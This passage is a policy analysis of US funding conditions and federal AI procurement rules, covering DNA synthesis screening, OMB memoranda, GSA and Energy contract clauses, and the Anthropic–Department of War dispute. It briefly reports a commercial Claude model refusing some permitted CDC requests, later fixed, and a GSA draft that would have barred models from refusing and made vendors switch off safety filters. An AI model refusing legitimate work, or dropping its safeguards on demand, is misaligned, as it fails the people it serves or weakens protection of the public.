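The penalties are also heavier. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding, up to five years without eligibility for more, and liability under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university has good reason to block purchases from uncertified suppliers centrally instead of trusting each laboratory to check.

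The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so nobody can yet measure its results. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on coverage in the journal Science, reports that biosecurity specialists gave it a qualified welcome. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order fragments shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule covers new benchtop machines, but many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines but does not require it.

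Private buyers are still the largest gap. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but NTI stresses that nothing requires them to. The policy only "encourages" wider screening. In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* had urged Congress to support screening outside federally funded research and to write the funding condition itself into law.

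In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter in favour of a law making screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support this, because they would no longer lose orders to competitors that don't. Similarly, hospitals had less to fear from desegregating once their rivals had to do it too. For the AI companies, compulsory screening puts the cost of a safeguard on another industry, although it would also protect the public if their own models' safeguards failed.

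Science agencies could easily write a similar rule for AI, letting grant holders use only models whose developers had run specified safety tests. But the DNA rule puts pressure on suppliers because funded researchers make up a large share of their market, and those researchers almost certainly account for a far smaller share of a frontier developer's sales. An AI rule would put the most pressure on companies that make specialised models for biologists.

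### Public support for AI developers

Much federal support for AI reaches frontier developers only indirectly. Research grants go mostly to universities. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024, gives academic researchers computing time, and OpenAI and Anthropic joined it as contributors. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, so the money went to manufacturers such as Intel and TSMC. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion to help restart its nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy.

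A condition on any of these payments binds only the chipmaker or power company that receives it, unless the agency also adds terms for the AI developer that benefits. Such conditions can still be demanding. Companies that took CHIPS Act money generally had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, even in factories the United States had not paid for. The government could in principle ask subsidised chipmakers to sell only to AI developers that protect their model weights. That would threaten a developer's supply of computing power, which matters far more to it than its federal sales. But the chipmaker would have to police its customers, and it would want a much larger subsidy for doing so.

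In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that includes risks from AI, as the title of Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) indicates. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk research. As he described it, this accountability does not fall on the companies that supply them with general-purpose models.

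### Data centres on federal land

Land is a more direct form of support. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease out sites for AI data centres that would each draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the American Public Power Association, the departments would also help developers get permits and connect to the grid.

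The leases were to require developers, among other conditions, to secure enough new clean power to match their data centres' electricity use hour by hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

A lease could just as easily include security and testing terms. An agency could require a developer to guard any model weights stored on the site, or to let government evaluators test any model trained there. The testing requirement would need careful drafting, because a developer can train a model in several places and move it in minutes. If it applied only to work done on federal land, the developer could finish the most sensitive stage of training elsewhere.

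A federal site is valuable mainly because it can let a developer open a data centre sooner. Suppose a data centre would earn $1 billion a year in profit, and federal land would let it open a year sooner than a private site. The developer would gain about $1 billion by accepting the lease. That is about three times the $340 million in yearly profit from federal sales at stake in the earlier example, and it could pay for a large testing programme. If a private site were available just as quickly, the gain would be close to zero.

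Once a developer has spent tens of billions of dollars building a data centre on federal land, it cannot move the site, so losing the lease would be a disaster. But an agency that wanted the data centre built would be reluctant to close it over a late test report. Smaller penalties written into the lease, such as a higher rent until the developer complies, would be more credible.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 after 190 days, on 23 July 2025, through Executive Order 14318, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. The new order kept the offer of federal land. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), it speeds up environmental reviews and instructs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to authorise data centres on suitable federal sites. Conditions in a lease signed before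 such a change would normally still apply, because the lease is a contract. Executive Order 14141 was revoked too soon to provide much evidence about how developers respond to its terms.

### Broadband grants and state AI laws

The Trump administration has also tried to use a funding condition to discourage states from regulating AI. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. After the administration rewrote the programme's rules in 2025 to make construction cheaper, about $20 billion was left over, which states had hoped to spend on other purposes.

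In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. In the passage Telecompetitor quotes, these include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. States with such laws would be ineligible for leftover money from the BEAD broadband programme "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as quoted in *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, had 90 days to publish the terms.

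A law that made developers publish safety tests or report incidents could fall into the second category, but only if requiring the disclosure was unconstitutional. Courts have not settled how much disclosure a state may require, so a legislator considering such a bill could not know whether it would put the state's money at risk.

The condition is legally doubtful. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) objected in March that Congress had listed what states could spend the money on, so an agency could not add requirements of its own. States could also invoke the constitutional limits on grants described earlier, especially the need for clear notice and for a connection between the condition and the programme. It is hard to see how a rule on testing language models affects laying broadband cable to a farm, even though both concern technology.

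The argument that states have no real choice looks weaker. $20 billion split equally among 50 states would be $400 million each, a one-time loss of 0.8% of a year's budget for a state that spends $50 billion a year. In the Medicaid case, states stood to lose more than 10% of their budgets every year.

NTIA missed its deadline of 11 March 2026, saying it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised lawmakers guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September the agency opened some of the money to new bids for connecting homes that earlier rounds had missed, but put off its decision on other uses (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month, states were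 still waiting to learn how they could use all the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

The delay weakened the threat because states without AI laws were also waiting for the rules. By September, a legislature that had dropped an AI bill to protect its broadband money had gained nothing it could spend. Illinois went ahead with its audit requirement for frontier models anyway. Some legislators elsewhere may have held back, since a vague threat can discourage a bill before anyone introduces it, but bills fail for many reasons, and it would be very hard to tell which ones failed because of the threat to broadband money.

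## Federal memoranda and contract clauses on buying AI, 2024 to 2026

Between March 2024 and December 2025, OMB sent federal agencies five memoranda on using and buying AI. The first four mostly concerned harm from an agency's own use of AI, such as a wrong decision about someone's benefits. The fifth concerned political bias in language models. None required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it to the government.

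The memoranda bind agencies, and the contracts that agencies then write may ask less of vendors.

### The 2024 memoranda and their replacements

OMB issued the first memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. It set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, such as systems that screen job applicants or control dams. By 1 December 2024, an agency had to assess each such system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the project evaluate it, and monitor it in use. An agency that couldn't do this had to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer waived a practice or OMB granted an extension of up to a year.

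M-24-10 also encouraged agencies buying generative AI, particularly "dual-use foundation models", to ask for the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Biden's AI order had defined dual-use foundation models to include those that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. The advice could have become a safety condition on developers, but agencies were free to ignore it, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

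The second memorandum, M-24-18, covered purchasing. It required agencies to obtain the documents they needed for M-24-10's checks and to have vendors report serious AI incidents, normally within 72 hours. These terms applied to contracts solicited from 23 March 2025. OMB replaced both memoranda eleven days later, on 3 April, so the incident rule could have applied to very few contracts.

The replacement memoranda kept much of the earlier structure. M-25-21 merged the two risk categories into "high-impact" AI. In its 2026 letter applying the rules, the Department of Energy defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until April 2026 to make such systems meet the new minimum practices, and chief AI officers could still grant waivers.

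Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on how an agency uses it. A language model is high-impact if it ranks disability claims, but not if it only drafts press releases, even if it could also help someone build a weapon.

M-25-22 replaced the earlier purchasing memorandum and took effect for new solicitations in the autumn of 2025. According to the Energy letter's summary of current policy, agencies must prioritise American AI, settle who owns data and intellectual property, and stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission.

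### M-26-04 and the "Unbiased AI Principles"

On 11 December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04 to carry out the president's July order on "woke AI". It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires the model to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from deliberately building political judgements into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find them.

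Agencies must put these principles into every new contract for a language model. They must also ask each vendor for at least four things:

1. an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the product;
2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores;
3. guides that help people use the product properly; and
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

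The card is the item most relevant to safety, because frontier developers often publish the results of dangerous-capability tests in their cards. But M-26-04 does not list the risks a card must cover, so a vendor could satisfy the request with a card that left out bioweapons and cyberattacks.

The memorandum suggests that an agency wanting more assurance ask for information on system prompts, safety filters, bias tests, training done abroad and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The agency can also ask an intermediary how it has altered the developer's model. But such requests should focus on actions "directly relevant to the Principles", so an official who wanted results from a bioweapons test would need another reason to ask.

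A footnote allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly to compare bids if they state this in the solicitation. Good documentation would then help distinguish one bid from another.

The memorandum says agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a vendor's contract if it refuses to correct a breach. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and, where practicable, add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

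| Memorandum | Duties on agencies | Duties on vendors, once in a contract | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (March 2024) | Assess, test and monitor AI that affects rights or safety; publish a yearly inventory | None required; agencies could ask for red-teaming results | Agency stops using the system, unless it has a waiver or extension |
| M-24-18 (September 2024) | Write risk management into AI contracts | Supply documents; report serious incidents | Ordinary contract remedies |
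| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Assess, test and monitor high-impact AI; publish a yearly inventory | None directly | Agency stops using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Protect government data; avoid dependence on one vendor; prefer American AI | No training on non-public government data without permission | Ordinary contract remedies |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Put the two principles into contracts; let staff report violations | Follow the principles; supply the four items, and more if asked | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |

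### How far agencies complied

Agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses are the main public evidence of compliance. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the early inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses.

At the end of 2024 agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, at least 227 of which affected rights or safety. More than 200 uses received extensions beyond M-24-10's December deadline. Agencies may have begun applying the minimum practices to these uses, but they did not yet have to follow them in full. Agencies also decided for themselves which systems affected rights or safety, so an agency that classified a system too leniently could avoid the practices without appearing to break any rule.

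In July 2025 the auditors reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year.

The Department of Energy's letter applying M-26-04 is dated 8 May 2026, 58 days after OMB's deadline. GSA circulated a draft clause applying the memorandum five days before the deadline, but the final clause took effect 222 days after the deadline. Both agencies may have written temporary terms into individual contracts in the meantime.

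### The Department of Energy's clause

The letter accompanying the Energy Department's clause also puts duties on the department itself. Before asking for bids, the office that wants the AI must classify the planned use as low, moderate or high impact. A high-impact purchase needs written agreement from the chief AI officer, a legal review and approval from cybersecurity staff. Before anyone uses the system, it must pass tests for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness.

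The Department of Energy also wants solicitations to include evaluation criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability". A developer with a strong testing programme could therefore score better, although under the letter officials decide what such a programme should contain.

The clause comes closest to frontier safety in its rules on disclosure. If the government asks, the contractor must describe the red-teaming and adversarial testing done before deployment, and the safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. It must also give advance notice of changes to those policies that are reasonably likely to affect the safety of the outputs the government uses. An official could use these terms to learn whether a developer had tested if its model would help with nerve agents, but a developer that had run no such test could say so without breaking the clause.

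The clause binds subcontractors at every tier, but the letter exempts the department's management and operating contracts because officials found the policy hard to apply to research. Private organisations run most of the national laboratories under such contracts, so the exemption covers many of the places where scientists are most likely to use a frontier model on sensitive subjects.

### GSA's March 2026 draft

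GSA's clause has a wider reach because GSA's contracts serve agencies across the government. Holland & Knight (2026) traced the first draft to January 2026. The version that alarmed companies was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which GSA published on 6 March. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* explained that GSA released it as part of a routine update to its main purchasing schedule and at first gave companies only until 20 March to comment. GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April.

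The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause overrode any conflicting vendor terms. The Department of War made a similar "any lawful use" demand of Anthropic, which the next section covers.

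The draft's funding condition could have made a developer drop a safety practice. Suppose a health agency asked a model how a modified flu virus would spread, and the developer's filter blocked the question because it was too close to weapons research. No law requires the filter, so it would probably count as a discretionary policy, and the developer would have had to switch it off for the agency.

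GSA wrote that the draft's ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore have kept training that made its model decline dangerous requests, but not a separate filter that blocked them. The draft also let the vendor and the agency revise the licence for a particular order, though only if the agency agreed.

GSA's draft was also hard to reconcile with M-26-04, in which OMB had just told agencies to ask vendors for their acceptable use policies. The draft would override those policies wherever they forbade a lawful use.

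### From the draft to the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026. The official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), set a 3 August deadline for comments, before the agency decided whether to use a class deviation or formal rulemaking. The new draft applied to fewer contracts, but the law firm PilieroMazza judged its duties far more detailed and enforceable for the contractors it did cover.

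GSA chose the faster route and released the final text as a class deviation in late September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data; common products such as word processors exempt | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools |
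| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals under vendor policy | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Vendor "must ensure" compliance | Mostly removed; "reasonable efforts" on accuracy |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening based on risk | Limits remain, but need not be passed on for fully open models |
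| Subcontractors | Main contractor answers for every AI provider | Duties depend on the supplier's role | Duties passed on only to suppliers that handle government data |
| Breaches to report | No general duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material breaches, within 72 hours |
| Suspension of the model | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap left blank for each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

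The ban on refusals and the broad licence most threatened developers' safeguards, and GSA retreated on both in June. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA had removed the ban. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described the agency as "pulling back" from the licence. PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, welcomed "a narrower license grant", which shows that some licence remained. Will's account of the changes between June and the final text does not mention either March term returning.

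The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to another Wiley alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This override matters less without the ban on refusals. If the clause does not require a model to answer every lawful request, a developer's policy against uses such as weapons design probably does not conflict with it.

GSA tightened its political neutrality requirements in the June draft, then loosened them in the final clause. The March draft required only "commercial efforts" and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The June draft dropped the example but made compliance absolute, so a vendor would have broken its contract whenever its model was untruthful. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and drops the ban on embedding "partisan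 or ideological judgments". Vendors must still hand over, on request, the methods they use to test for violations of the two principles.

The cap on shutdown costs limits one of the clause's harsher penalties. A vendor terminated for cause from a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000 in shutdown costs. On one of the $1 deals that GSA signed in 2025, the cap would have been 25 cents.

### The objections behind the changes

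Many of the final changes closely match requests from industry. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected that no current language model can guarantee truthful answers. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, and GSA adopted something close to that. It also objected to the blank liability cap and the duty to report every breach, however minor, and GSA changed both.

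The Coalition's most important objection was that its members lack bargaining power. Most of them build on or use someone else's model. It said that major developers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate, and that they do not sign a separate statement of compliance for each contract. This is evidence against Tillipman's expectation that main contractors will pass federal obligations down to developers, at least when the contractor is small. The Coalition had an interest in emphasising this weakness, but an earlier draft of the clause had also made contractors responsible for suppliers they could not control.

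It suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the frontier developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. A safety condition could work the same way. GSA would be more likely to succeed by negotiating once with each of a dozen developers than resellers would be by making thousands of requests.

Larger companies criticized the June draft for different reasons. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its own platform, said it should not be responsible for models it does not control, and it urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that the rule would place duties on publishers of open models, which anyone can download, even though those publishers might never see government data or have any relationship with the government. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments. Some companies warned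 that they might sell to the government through routes other than GSA.

GSA accepted much of Nvidia's reasoning. The company's Bruce Andrews argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule makes sense for a clause about protecting government data, but a safety condition needs to follow the model's authorship. If a cloud company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the original developer never handles the agency's data, so a clause built on Nvidia's principle would not cover the developer, even though no other company could have tested the model during training.

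Civil liberties groups worried most that officials would use the neutrality rules to punish views they disliked. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups signed a letter opposing the rules. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the language and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center thought the final version left fewer openings for political pressure, but said an official could still use the accuracy standard to coerce a vendor.

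The Foundation's legal director, Corynne McSherry, objected to another provision that remained in the clause. It still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" without giving vendors a clear way to know what that means. The objection has some merit on safety grounds too, because a vendor that can lose a contract over an undefined term may make its model avoid political subjects instead of testing it more carefully.

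GSA took one definition almost directly from Tillipman's comments at a July listening session. Tillipman had proposed a test for when records of the government's AI use need protection, even if they contain no documents or prompts. The final clause protects records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities.

### Exemptions and gaps

M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Military planning and intelligence analysis can therefore fall outside the rules, although a model's mistakes or hidden behaviour could do the most damage there. OMB points to separate policies for national security systems, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

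Agencies do not have to apply M-26-04 to a model they get under a free open-source licence, but they should check the model before use. AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration is also exempt.

The same office software could be exempt under one agency's contract and covered under another's. The Energy letter gives Microsoft Office as an example of a common product that may be exempt because AI is only a minor part of it. GSA's June draft had a similar exemption for word processors. The Coalition asked GSA to widen it to business software with built-in AI, but the final clause expressly applies to document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature.

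The clause may also make it harder for developers to have staff review suspicious conversations, which is one way they look for misuse. The March draft called for "eyes off" handling of government data, with human review only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents. The Coalition complained that the June version did not say whether staff could review outputs for safety or abuse. The final clause lets security and maintenance providers see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer could reasonably argue that catching misuse is part of security, but a cautious one might monitor government accounts less closely than private ones, which would help an intruder with a stolen government login.

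### Testing by vendors and by the government

Under M-26-04, agencies rely largely on what vendors tell them. They ask for the vendor's own bias tests and benchmark scores, and the memorandum does not require anyone else to repeat them.

GSA's clause gives the government more power by letting officials run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety", unsolicited ideological content and other factors they choose. The March draft let them test at any time and required the vendor to provide the necessary tools. The government had no duty to reveal its test questions. Keeping them secret makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass, but also harder to challenge a mistaken result.

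The clause gives agencies the right to test a model but does not require them to, so an agency with no one qualified to evaluate a model can comply without ever running a test. The March draft also applied the right to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". An agency that ran tests would therefore learn how the government's version behaved after purchase, but little about a more capable model that the developer had not yet released.

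### How long the rules will last

M-26-04 is due to expire about 13 months before the next presidential inauguration, but the contract terms based on it could last longer. The Energy letter stays in force until the department replaces or cancels it, and GSA's deviation lasts until the agency rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule.

The 2024 memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 were in force for 371 and 191 days respectively. When new memoranda replaced them, agencies that had spent most of 2024 designing checks for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems had to reorganise those checks around a different category. Some of the work carried over, because the new memoranda also required impact assessments and testing. Vendors' preparations for the 72-hour incident rule were less useful under the new memoranda.

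### What the clauses require on dangerous capabilities

All three versions of the GSA clause require a contractor to tell the government within seven days about certain changes that weaken a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". Suppose a developer loosens the filter that stops its model from writing malicious software. If the change is large enough, the contractor must report it, and the agency can suspend the model. The developer does not have to restore the filter, warn its other customers or wait for an answer before making the change. If the contractor is a reseller, it may not know that the filter has changed. The Coalition raised this problem and asked GSA to limit the duty to changes a contractor could reasonably discover.

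The March and June drafts defined reportable incidents narrowly. They borrowed their definition from federal information security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems. A model giving a member of the public useful instructions for making a pathogen would not have counted as an incident, because it involved no security breach. The Coalition wanted clarity for its members and asked GSA to define AI incidents as a separate category. That change would also help anyone who wanted developers to report dangerous model behaviour.

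The June draft may have covered theft of model weights, since it applied to any incident "affecting any contractors" that handled government data, and such a theft certainly compromises confidential information. But a developer could argue that a clause about safeguarding government data does not apply to its own files. Even if the clause did apply, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours but would not have to meet any particular standard for preventing it. M-26-04 mentions model weights only to advise agencies against demanding them from vendors, which avoids creating extra copies that could be stolen.

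An agency could reward safety testing without a new memorandum. It must already ask each vendor for a model, system or data card, and OMB lets it use that disclosure to compare bids. In its solicitation, the agency could name the dangerous capabilities the card should cover and give a higher score to developers that had tested for them.

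## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the Department of War tried to use its buying power to make Anthropic drop two safety restrictions on its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department barred it from military work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes.

### The contract and its two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department of War awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what happened next.

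The department used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

These bans were only promises in a contract. After delivery, Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, alter the model, or shut it down.

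### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy by ordering staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. Techdirt quotes his instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints". GSA's March draft clause for civilian agencies had similar wording.

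Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

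Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The government then acted quickly:

- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.
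- On 4 March Anthropic received notice of the designation. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a revised draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
- On 5 March, by Lin's account, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The appeals court in the second case dated the order 6 March.
- On 9 March Anthropic went to court in both San Francisco and Washington.

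### Why neither side gave way

Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet do it reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

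The department also partly controls the limits on autonomous weapons. The main policy is an internal directive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that Congress requires the secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days. The department could therefore loosen the directive before telling Congress.

The department's main argument was that a private company should not be able to forbid lawful military operations, because it lacks the government's accountability. The president answers to voters, and Congress and the courts set legal limits on the armed forces. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the government's top lawyer at the time, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer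 (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought the military could not be sure of relying on a critical tool if the supplier reserved control over its lawful uses.

Officials pointed to three incidents. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

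A commander could reasonably worry about having to call a supplier during an operation. The other two incidents are weaker evidence. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the overseas use, and the company worked with the health agency to fix the refusals.

All three incidents are better reasons to choose another supplier than to label Anthropic a security risk. The department replied that ending its own contract would not be enough, because Claude could still reach its systems through contractors. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already address risky subcontractors.

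### Two statutes and two courts

Section 3252 of the defence code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign spies or other enemies might tamper with military computer systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies challenging an exclusion under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice.

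| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| While the case was pending | Judge blocked the designation on 26 March | Court refused to pause the exclusion on 8 April |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

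Together, the rulings let the department bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Other agencies may buy Claude, and contractors may use it for their private customers.

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. But she held that Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

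The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin did not believe this. The department had worked under the two bans for about two years without calling them a security risk, and it raised that concern only after the dispute reached the press. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

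She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence, and the day after the designation, Michael thought a deal was close. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Like Judge Burroughs in the Harvard case, Lin declined to apply the Umbehr balancing test for contractors' speech and said the result would be the same under it. She reasoned that telling private companies to stop dealing with each other goes well beyond the government's role as a customer.

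The designation failed under the statute too. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, so a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic showed that the department tests each new version before using it.

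The department had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not include the discussion of less intrusive measures that the law requires. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The department conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity but would not agree to an injunction against the ban.

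### How the D.C. Circuit read "supply chain risk"

The D.C. Circuit's case turned largely on one word. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. To "manipulate" something means to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, with or without a bad motive.
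2. To "deny" means to decline to grant or allow.
3. Anthropic controls what Claude does by training each new version, and it builds in restrictions on certain tasks.
4. Claude might therefore fail to do something the military wanted, which is a risk the act covers.

The definitions in the first two steps come from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and he did not accuse the company of bad faith.

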